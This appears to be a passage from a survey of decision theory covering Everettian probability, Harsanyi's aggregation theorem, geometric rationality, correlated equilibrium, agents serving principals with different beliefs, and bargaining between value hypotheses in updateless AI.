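If each of these Veras cares only about her own payoff, each would choose the gamble between 3 and nothing over a sure 1, because the gamble is worth 1.5 to her. This counts in favour of the unequal option, since everyone it affects would choose it at that moment. But Vera has to decide before the split. Greaves discusses a principle that would connect the two decisions, on which you should adopt a strategy now if you would rationally adopt it later and will learn nothing relevant in the meantime. Someone who wants her successors to be equal can reject this principle, because her successors want something different from what she wants.

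Wilson restores uncertainty before the measurement. On his view, the worlds run side by side from the beginning, exactly alike up to the measurement and different afterwards, rather than sharing a past and then dividing. Each contains its own Vera, who can wonder whether hers is a world where the result is "up". He also treats each world as a separate possibility, and takes "actual" to refer to the speaker's own world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's own location. Only one result will then be actual for Vera, as in an ordinary lottery.

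| | Before the measurement | After it, before Vera looks |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves | one Vera, who is certain of what will happen | several successors, each unsure which she is |
| Sebens and Carroll | one Vera, who is certain of what will happen | several successors, with credences equal to the weights |
| Wilson | many Veras, each unsure which world is hers | the same Veras, still unsure |

Wilson's account also supports branching indifference. Extra branches with the same reward are only extra ways for that reward to be actual, and Vera has no more reason to care about them than about an irrelevant die roll. But he grants that the physics doesn't determine whether worlds overlap or run side by side. He recommends the side-by-side picture for its theoretical advantages, including that it makes sense of probability.

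In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) doubts that uncertainty about one's place within a single world can do what Sebens and Carroll want it to do. Suppose someone makes two copies of a woman, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before they see their hair, each copy wonders which she is. No physical process put her into one body and not the other, so her credences can't reflect how such a process works. By contrast, if you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your biology determined when you woke, and your credences can reflect that.

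Adlam argues that rationality never requires particular credences in cases like that of the copies, which arguably include Everettian branches. When someone bets, these credences only express what that person is trying to achieve. Suppose "up" has a weight of 2/3. Vera will bet as though she were 2/3 confident of "up" if she wants the largest weighted total for her successors, but as though she were 1/2 confident if she counts the two outcomes equally. On this view, the credences that Sebens and Carroll derive amount to Greaves's degrees of care. They could answer that their principle concerns evidence, not goals, but Adlam also denies that popular constraints on these credences, such as giving equal credence to each copy, are basic requirements of rational belief.

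Wilson can avoid this criticism if each branch is a separate possible world, because Vera is then uncertain which possible world is actual. Adlam counts the whole multiverse as one possible world because its parts usually either could affect one another or have common causes. But even if Wilson is right, the Veras in other worlds are as real as the one who is choosing. Wilson assumes that people care only about what is actual for them. A Vera who also cares about the others could accept his account of probability and still choose 1 for everyone.

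## Agents with different preferences who act as one

Vera and her successors may want different things, and so may the members of any group. Anna and Ben lost $100 to the car dealer because she preferred red cars and he preferred blue ones. Voting wouldn't reliably protect a group from such losses. Suppose three partners rank three cars in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they decide by majority, a dealer can lead them from C to B to A and back to C, as the dean led the job candidate in a circle, even though each partner's ranking is transitive.

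### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi worked out what a group's ranking must look like if the group is to satisfy expected utility theory. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, relied on three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
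- The group respects unanimity: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

We can prove this for Anna and Ben in a simple case. Suppose the prizes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) are available, where the first number is the prize's worth to Anna and the second is its worth to Ben. Let L be a lottery worth *x* to Anna and *y* to Ben, where *x* and *y* aren't negative and add up to at most 1. Let M be a lottery that yields (1, 0) with probability *x*, (0, 1) with probability *y*, and (0, 0) otherwise.

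1. M is also worth *x* to Anna and *y* to Ben, so both are indifferent between L and M.
2. By unanimity, the group is indifferent between them too.
3. Suppose the group gives (0, 0) a utility of 0, (1, 0) a utility of *a*, and (0, 1) a utility of *b*. The group's expected utility for M is then *ax* + *by*, so this is also its utility for L.

The last step uses the group's own independence axiom. The general theorem covers any number of people and doesn't need these convenient prizes.

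So Anna and Ben can act as one agent even if they disagree about colours. If their household gives slightly more weight to Anna's taste, it may pay to swap to red, but it won't then pay to swap back.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can double all of Ben's numbers and halve his weight without changing the group's ranking. According to Harsanyi, whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much we know about the individuals. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem allows some people to count for more than others, and that equal weights require a further assumption. Likewise, if Vera and her successors met Harsanyi's conditions, she would have to add up their utilities with some weights, but these needn't be the weights of the branches.

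Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem had much to do with ethics. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend its relevance by starting with someone who already ranks riskless outcomes by a utilitarian sum. They argue that if this ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem's formula is a weighted version of that sum.

### Fair lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond accepted independence for individuals but objected to assuming it for groups. Suppose Anna and Ben both want a prize that they can't divide. It is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and they have equal weights. Giving it to Anna produces a total of 1, and so does tossing a coin for it, so by Harsanyi's formula the group must be indifferent between the two. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a chance.

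The mother in Machina's example, who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets the treat, has the same preference. Gustafsson and Fallenstein replied that fairness belongs in the description of the outcome, and a group can give the same reply. If being passed over without a toss makes Ben worse off by 0.1, giving the prize to Anna outright is worth only 0.9 in total, so the group should toss the coin.

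But in Harsanyi's framework this reply works only if some member of the group cares about fairness. Suppose Anna and Ben care only about who gets the prize. Each is then indifferent between Anna winning it in a fair toss and Anna receiving it without a toss. By unanimity the group must be indifferent too, however finely we describe the outcomes. A group that values fairness when none of its members do must give up either unanimity or independence.

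One could also deny that the preference for tossing a coin is good evidence about how to add up utilities. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about what goals to give an AI, argues that our intuitions about distributing good things aren't reliable for distributing utility. An extra $1,000 usually adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, so a plain sum of utilities can favour sharing money. But this doesn't remove Diamond's problem, because the prize in his case can't be shared.

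### Multiplying the partners' utilities

Scott Garrabrant, whose doubts about updating led him to reject the usual arguments for independence, also rejects the axiom because of cases like Diamond's. He calls his alternative geometric rationality. In its simplest form, two partners with equal standing work out what each lottery is worth to each of them and then multiply the two expected utilities:

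| Option | Worth to Anna | Worth to Ben | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna gets the prize | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben gets the prize | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| they toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The coin scores higher than both of the options it mixes, which independence forbids. This happens because Anna and Ben average their utilities across outcomes before multiplying them. If they multiplied their utilities within each outcome and then averaged the products, the coin would also score 0, and they would be maximising the expected value of a single utility function.

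Wei Dai had earlier described two AIs that would want a rule like Garrabrant's. One gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal is even slightly more likely to succeed. The AI with the less likely goal would refuse to merge on these terms, but both might accept an even chance of having their goal pursued. A commenter suggested that they toss a coin first and then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. This successor would maximise expected utility, although the pair did not when they preferred the toss to either goal.

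A pair that multiplies also has to stick to its plan. Suppose Anna has won the toss. If she and Ben consider only what they can still get, handing her the prize scores 0 again, so they would rather toss once more. They would do so even if the person tossing the coin kept a tenth of the prize each time, since another toss would be worth 0.45 to each of them, for a product of about 0.20. They would have the same reason to continue after every toss. To stop, they have to count the chance of winning that Ben already had, just as the resolute Maya counts risks that are over.

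Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, Alice and Bob. She would like to move to Atlanta and he would like to move to Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which would be far better for him and about as good for Alice as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these numbers fit his description:

| Plan | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
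| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California with probability 80%, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| California with probability 80%, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only possibilities, the couple choose Boston. If California is also possible, they plan to choose Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job, because he will have had a large chance of getting what he wants. If the job falls through, they won't pay even a penny to switch to Boston, because they still take that chance into account.

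Commenters raised several objections to the example, and one proposed including the job offer in the outcome. The couple could then have a single utility function that ranks Atlanta above Boston if they have lost a chance of moving to California, and Boston above Atlanta otherwise. This would restore independence by redescribing the outcomes, as Maya did when she included her disappointment. It would also make the value of living in Atlanta depend on a job that Bob never got.

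Another commenter said that Bob would do better to insure Alice by promising to compensate her if they ended up in Boston, and that both might prefer this to the plan with Atlanta. Garrabrant agreed that if the couple could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities. He had chosen a large decision as his example because compensation might not be possible in such a case.

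The same critic doubted that a couple has preferences at all, arguing that multiplication may be a sensible rule for settling disputes, but that Harsanyi showed only a weighted sum deserves to be called the group's preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be capable of preferences if the couple isn't, and he suspects that individuals treat their own conflicting desires in the same way. Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this disagreement because it assumes that the couple's preferences satisfy independence, the axiom Garrabrant rejects.

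### Coherence without a common ranking

A group may also avoid a sure loss without having a ranking of its own. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) imagine an outside observer who bets with every player in a game and doesn't care which of them pays her. The players are jointly coherent if their choices don't give her a risk-free profit.

The observer bases her bets on what the players choose. If Anna chooses one act over another, she presumably expects to do at least as well with it. Nau and McCardle therefore assume that she will accept a bet that pays the difference between what her act earns and what the alternative would have earned. The observer sets the stakes in advance and seals them in envelopes, which the players open after they have chosen.

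To see how she can profit, suppose Anna and Ben each choose left, middle or right. Anna wants to be on the opposite side from Ben, while Ben wants to be on the same side as Anna. Their payoffs in dollars, with Anna's first, are:

| | Ben: left | Ben: middle | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: left | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Anna: middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Anna: right | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

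Anna goes left because she expects Ben to go right. Ben also goes left, because he expects Anna to go left. Each choice is best given that player's beliefs, so the observer can't exploit either player separately. But the observer can offer both players a bet that choosing a side will earn more than staying in the middle would have. A player who picks a side gains $2 from this bet by outguessing the other, loses $5 if outguessed, and loses $1 if the other stays in the middle.

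If both pick sides, the observer pays one of them $2 and collects $5 from the other. If only one does, she collects $1. She breaks even if both stay in the middle and profits otherwise, so both staying in the middle is the only jointly coherent outcome.

Nau and McCardle prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has a positive probability in some correlated equilibrium, a concept due to the game theorist Robert Aumann. In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a combination of acts at random and tells each player only his or her own part. Nobody expects to gain by doing something else after hearing it. A traffic light works like this, since a driver who sees green knows that the cross traffic sees red. If p(a, s) is the probability that the device recommends act *a* to a player and acts *s* to the others, then for every player and every alternative *b*,

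Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0

where *u* is that player's payoff and the sum runs over everything the others might do. The expression in brackets is what the observer's bet pays the player. On average, therefore, none of her bets makes a profit for her under these probabilities. If she could profit from an outcome without risking a loss anywhere, and the outcome had a positive probability, her average profit would be positive, which is a contradiction. The converse follows from the same duality argument that gives a single coherent bettor a set of probabilities.

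Aumann assumed that all the players start with the same probabilities. Nau and McCardle proved that players who avoid every sure loss as a group must behave as though they do. By this standard, Christensen's spouses, who bet on opposite forecasts and lost $0.20, were incoherent as a pair, though neither was irrational.

Jointly coherent players needn't want the same things, as Anna and Ben's game shows, and they needn't do well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Irene played with her copy, a player always earns 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. Anyone who cooperates therefore accepts a bet that loses her 1 for certain, so the only jointly coherent outcome is mutual defection, which both players like less than mutual cooperation. But the bet compares the two acts while holding the other player's act fixed, as a causal theorist would. A player who cooperates because she takes it as evidence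 that her copy will cooperate would refuse the bet.

So far, everyone's utility has been linear in the currency of the payoffs. *Arbitrage-Free Equilibria of Noncooperative Games* extends the result to risk-averse players. The probabilities they must share are then no longer their true beliefs, because the odds they will accept also depend on how much an extra dollar matters to them in each outcome. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, applies the same principle to individuals, small groups and whole markets, none of which should offer an outsider a riskless profit.

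Correlated equilibrium also follows from comparing choices across games. Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, proposes requirements for the recommendations a device can make. If a set of recommendations is acceptable in each of two games, it should also be acceptable in a lottery between them. The same idea in individual choice is Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. Brandl also requires that the device never recommend an act that another act always beats, and that it treat duplicates of an act interchangeably. With some technical conditions, only correlated equilibrium satisfies these requirements.

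Brandl contrasts correlated equilibrium with coarse correlated equilibrium, which only requires each player to prefer always following the device to committing in advance to a fixed act. A player may accept this policy and still want to depart from it after hearing a particular recommendation. The difference is much like that between evaluating a policy and evaluating each act when the time comes.

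### Partners who expect different things

Nau and McCardle's players behave as though they assigned the same probabilities, and Harsanyi's group agrees on the odds of every lottery. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent, such as a robot or a company, that acts for people who disagree about the odds. These people want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for another. Each person judges policies by their own beliefs.

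In a version of their example, Anna and Ben will have one cake tomorrow. Each values the whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The weather doesn't affect how much they enjoy the cake, but Anna thinks rain is 90% likely and Ben thinks it is 10% likely. If they agree to split the cake equally, each gets 20. If they agree that Anna gets the whole cake in wet weather and Ben gets it in dry weather, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

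An agent that saw the weather and then chose using fixed weights couldn't carry out this agreement. If Anna's weight is *w*, giving her the cake scores 30*w*, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Ben scores 30(1 − *w*), whether or not it rains. Even an agent that broke ties according to the weather couldn't carry it out, because no value of *w* makes giving the cake to Anna and giving it to Ben both best.

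Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy maximises

w₁ × (its value by Anna's beliefs and utilities) + w₂ × (its value by Ben's)

for some weights chosen at the start. If the agent may also choose between policies at random, the pairs of values it can achieve form a convex region, and every efficient point on the edge of that region maximises some weighted sum. Once the agent has observed something, it has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that this person gave to the observation. Suppose the weights start equal and it rains. They become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Anna and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Ben, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Anna the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Ben scores 3.

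We can also describe the result as a single agent with one set of probabilities. It considers two hypotheses, each with a tag that says whose utilities count:

| Hypothesis | Chance of rain | Utilities to maximise | Probability at the start | Probability after rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | 0.9 | Anna's | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Ben's | 0.1 | Ben's | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Two people who share neither beliefs nor goals can act as one orthodox agent. This agent updates by conditionalisation, maximises expected utility and satisfies independence. Because no predictor is involved, it can also satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability. If the two people share their beliefs, observations don't change the weights on their utilities, which gives Harsanyi's formula.

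Critch (2017) acknowledges in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that the single agent is a convenient fiction. Rain is evidence that Anna forecasts the weather well, but not that her wishes deserve more weight. The agent treats it as evidence of both because the tag ties a view of how the world works to a view of what ought to happen. Critch suggests that someone torn between several such outlooks might experience the shift in weight as discovering the answer to a moral question.

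He also interprets the policy as a way of settling bets. An efficient policy already includes every bet that it could settle and that both partners would want to make. Christensen's spouses, by contrast, bet with a bookmaker when they disagreed. If they had had separate accounts, they could have bet with each other and kept the $0.20.

Yet the agreement over the cake produces a total utility of 30 whatever the weather, while splitting the cake produces 40. Anyone with a single forecast who gave Anna and Ben equal weight would split it. Anna and Ben both prefer the agreement only because each thinks the other's forecast is wrong. Critch and Russell assume that the partners know each other's beliefs and have already taken the disagreement into account. If Ben had seen a weather report that Anna had missed, she should change her forecast, and Critch suggests that she might give up some of her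 weight to learn what he knows.

Efficiency also doesn't determine how the partners should divide the benefits. A policy that serves only Anna can be efficient, but Ben won't agree to it if he can do better alone. Critch notes that both may have reason to exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement. After rain, Ben would like to renegotiate, so the agent must be able to keep the bargain when one of its owners no longer wants it to. The proof also evaluates each act without considering what the agent would do after other observations, which doesn't work if someone copies or simulates the agent. Critch knew of no corresponding theorem for such cases.

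### Trade between possible histories

Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, in the discussion of *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, that partners who never exist in the same history may still be able to cooperate. Suppose a fair coin determines whether Hugo or Thea will exist. Each can produce either 2 units of utility for themselves or 3 for the other. Before the toss, the policy of working for themselves is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to each of them, while the policy of working for each other is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5.

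Hugo and Thea can't meet or sign a contract, so each has to be able to work out whether the other would keep the deal. Nesov thought that anyone who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging should accept this trade as well. Hugo and Thea can make the trade without changing their preferences. In Nesov's view, we can describe the same system either as two agents who cooperate or as one merged agent.

Wei Dai wondered whether agents in all possible worlds might make such trades with one another and all end up serving a single compromise between their preferences. The compromise wouldn't have to take the form of expected utility. Nesov suggested that each agent would have influence roughly in proportion to how likely it had been to exist.

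One critic objected that this was only a Prisoner's Dilemma with the players in two possible worlds instead of two cells, and that Nesov hadn't explained why they would cooperate. Another said that Hugo can't produce anything of value to Thea in a world where she doesn't exist. Nesov replied that people care about what happens after their deaths, when they don't exist either, and the critic conceded. But someone can consistently care about a future that will happen without caring about a history that didn't happen. If Hugo cares only about what is actual, he loses 2 units in the trade and gains nothing.

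The trade conflicts with separability, because what Hugo should do after heads depends on what Thea would have done after tails. Nesov concluded from such trades that independence is only an approximation, but the example doesn't establish this, since the values 1 and 1.5 are ordinary expected utilities.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent who is unsure what to value may contain a similar conflict, between hypotheses instead of partners. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) discusses an updateless AI that must learn whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI gives each possibility a probability of 50% and will soon find out which is true. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and nothing under the puppy hypothesis. Puppies are harder to make, so a world full of them is worth only 90 under the puppy hypothesis.

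Everything depends on whether people's values extend to what the AI would have done in the other world. Demski calls hypotheses on which they do "nosy neighbours". The expected utilities are:

| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
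| make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about their own world, the updateless AI learns what they value and acts on it. If they care equally about both worlds, it makes rainbows even when it is certain that people value puppies.

Demski proposes that the hypotheses bargain. The fallback is what an updateful agent would do, which here is to make whatever people turn out to value, so no hypothesis does worse than it would under such an agent. The AI then looks for the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback, which is John Nash's bargaining solution. This rules out always making rainbows, because the puppy hypothesis would fall from 90 to 0. In this example, any change that benefits one hypothesis harms the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback. If it were easier to make rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow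 world, the two hypotheses could trade as Hugo and Thea do.

The proposal takes its product from Garrabrant but keeps the independence axiom. If no other policy improves on a given policy for every hypothesis, that policy also maximises expected utility under some probabilities. Demski calls these probabilities a fair prior, to distinguish them from the AI's honest ones. In the example, the fair prior gives puppies 10/19 instead of 1/2. All four policies then have an expected utility of about 94.7, so the fallback is optimal, but so are the other three. As with Critch's weights, the tie has to be broken some other way.

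Demski admits that the method fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Anything one gains, the other loses, so no bargain can benefit both. Even if a change helped every other hypothesis and left these two unaffected, the product of the gains would be zero, and the AI would be indifferent between that change and the fallback. Demski expects that, with machine learning, the AI will often consider so many hypotheses that each has an opposite, in which case no change is an improvement for all of them. He suggests that a sufficiently large coalition of hypotheses might bargain without the rest, but he doesn't work this out.

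A commenter found a simpler fault in the formula. If a policy leaves both of two hypotheses worse off than the fallback, both gains are negative but their product is positive, so the AI might choose that policy. The search therefore has to exclude policies that make any hypothesis worse off.

Another commenter questioned whether the AI was making a mistake. If people want their values to prevail in both worlds, whichever values they turn out to have, the AI might as well make rainbows, which take fewer resources. Demski agrees that this holds if the even split between puppies and rainbows describes what people actually want. But he is considering people who have one true set of values and don't yet know which it is. If they love puppies, a universe of rainbows is a disaster for them, and a high average across the two hypotheses doesn't make up for it.
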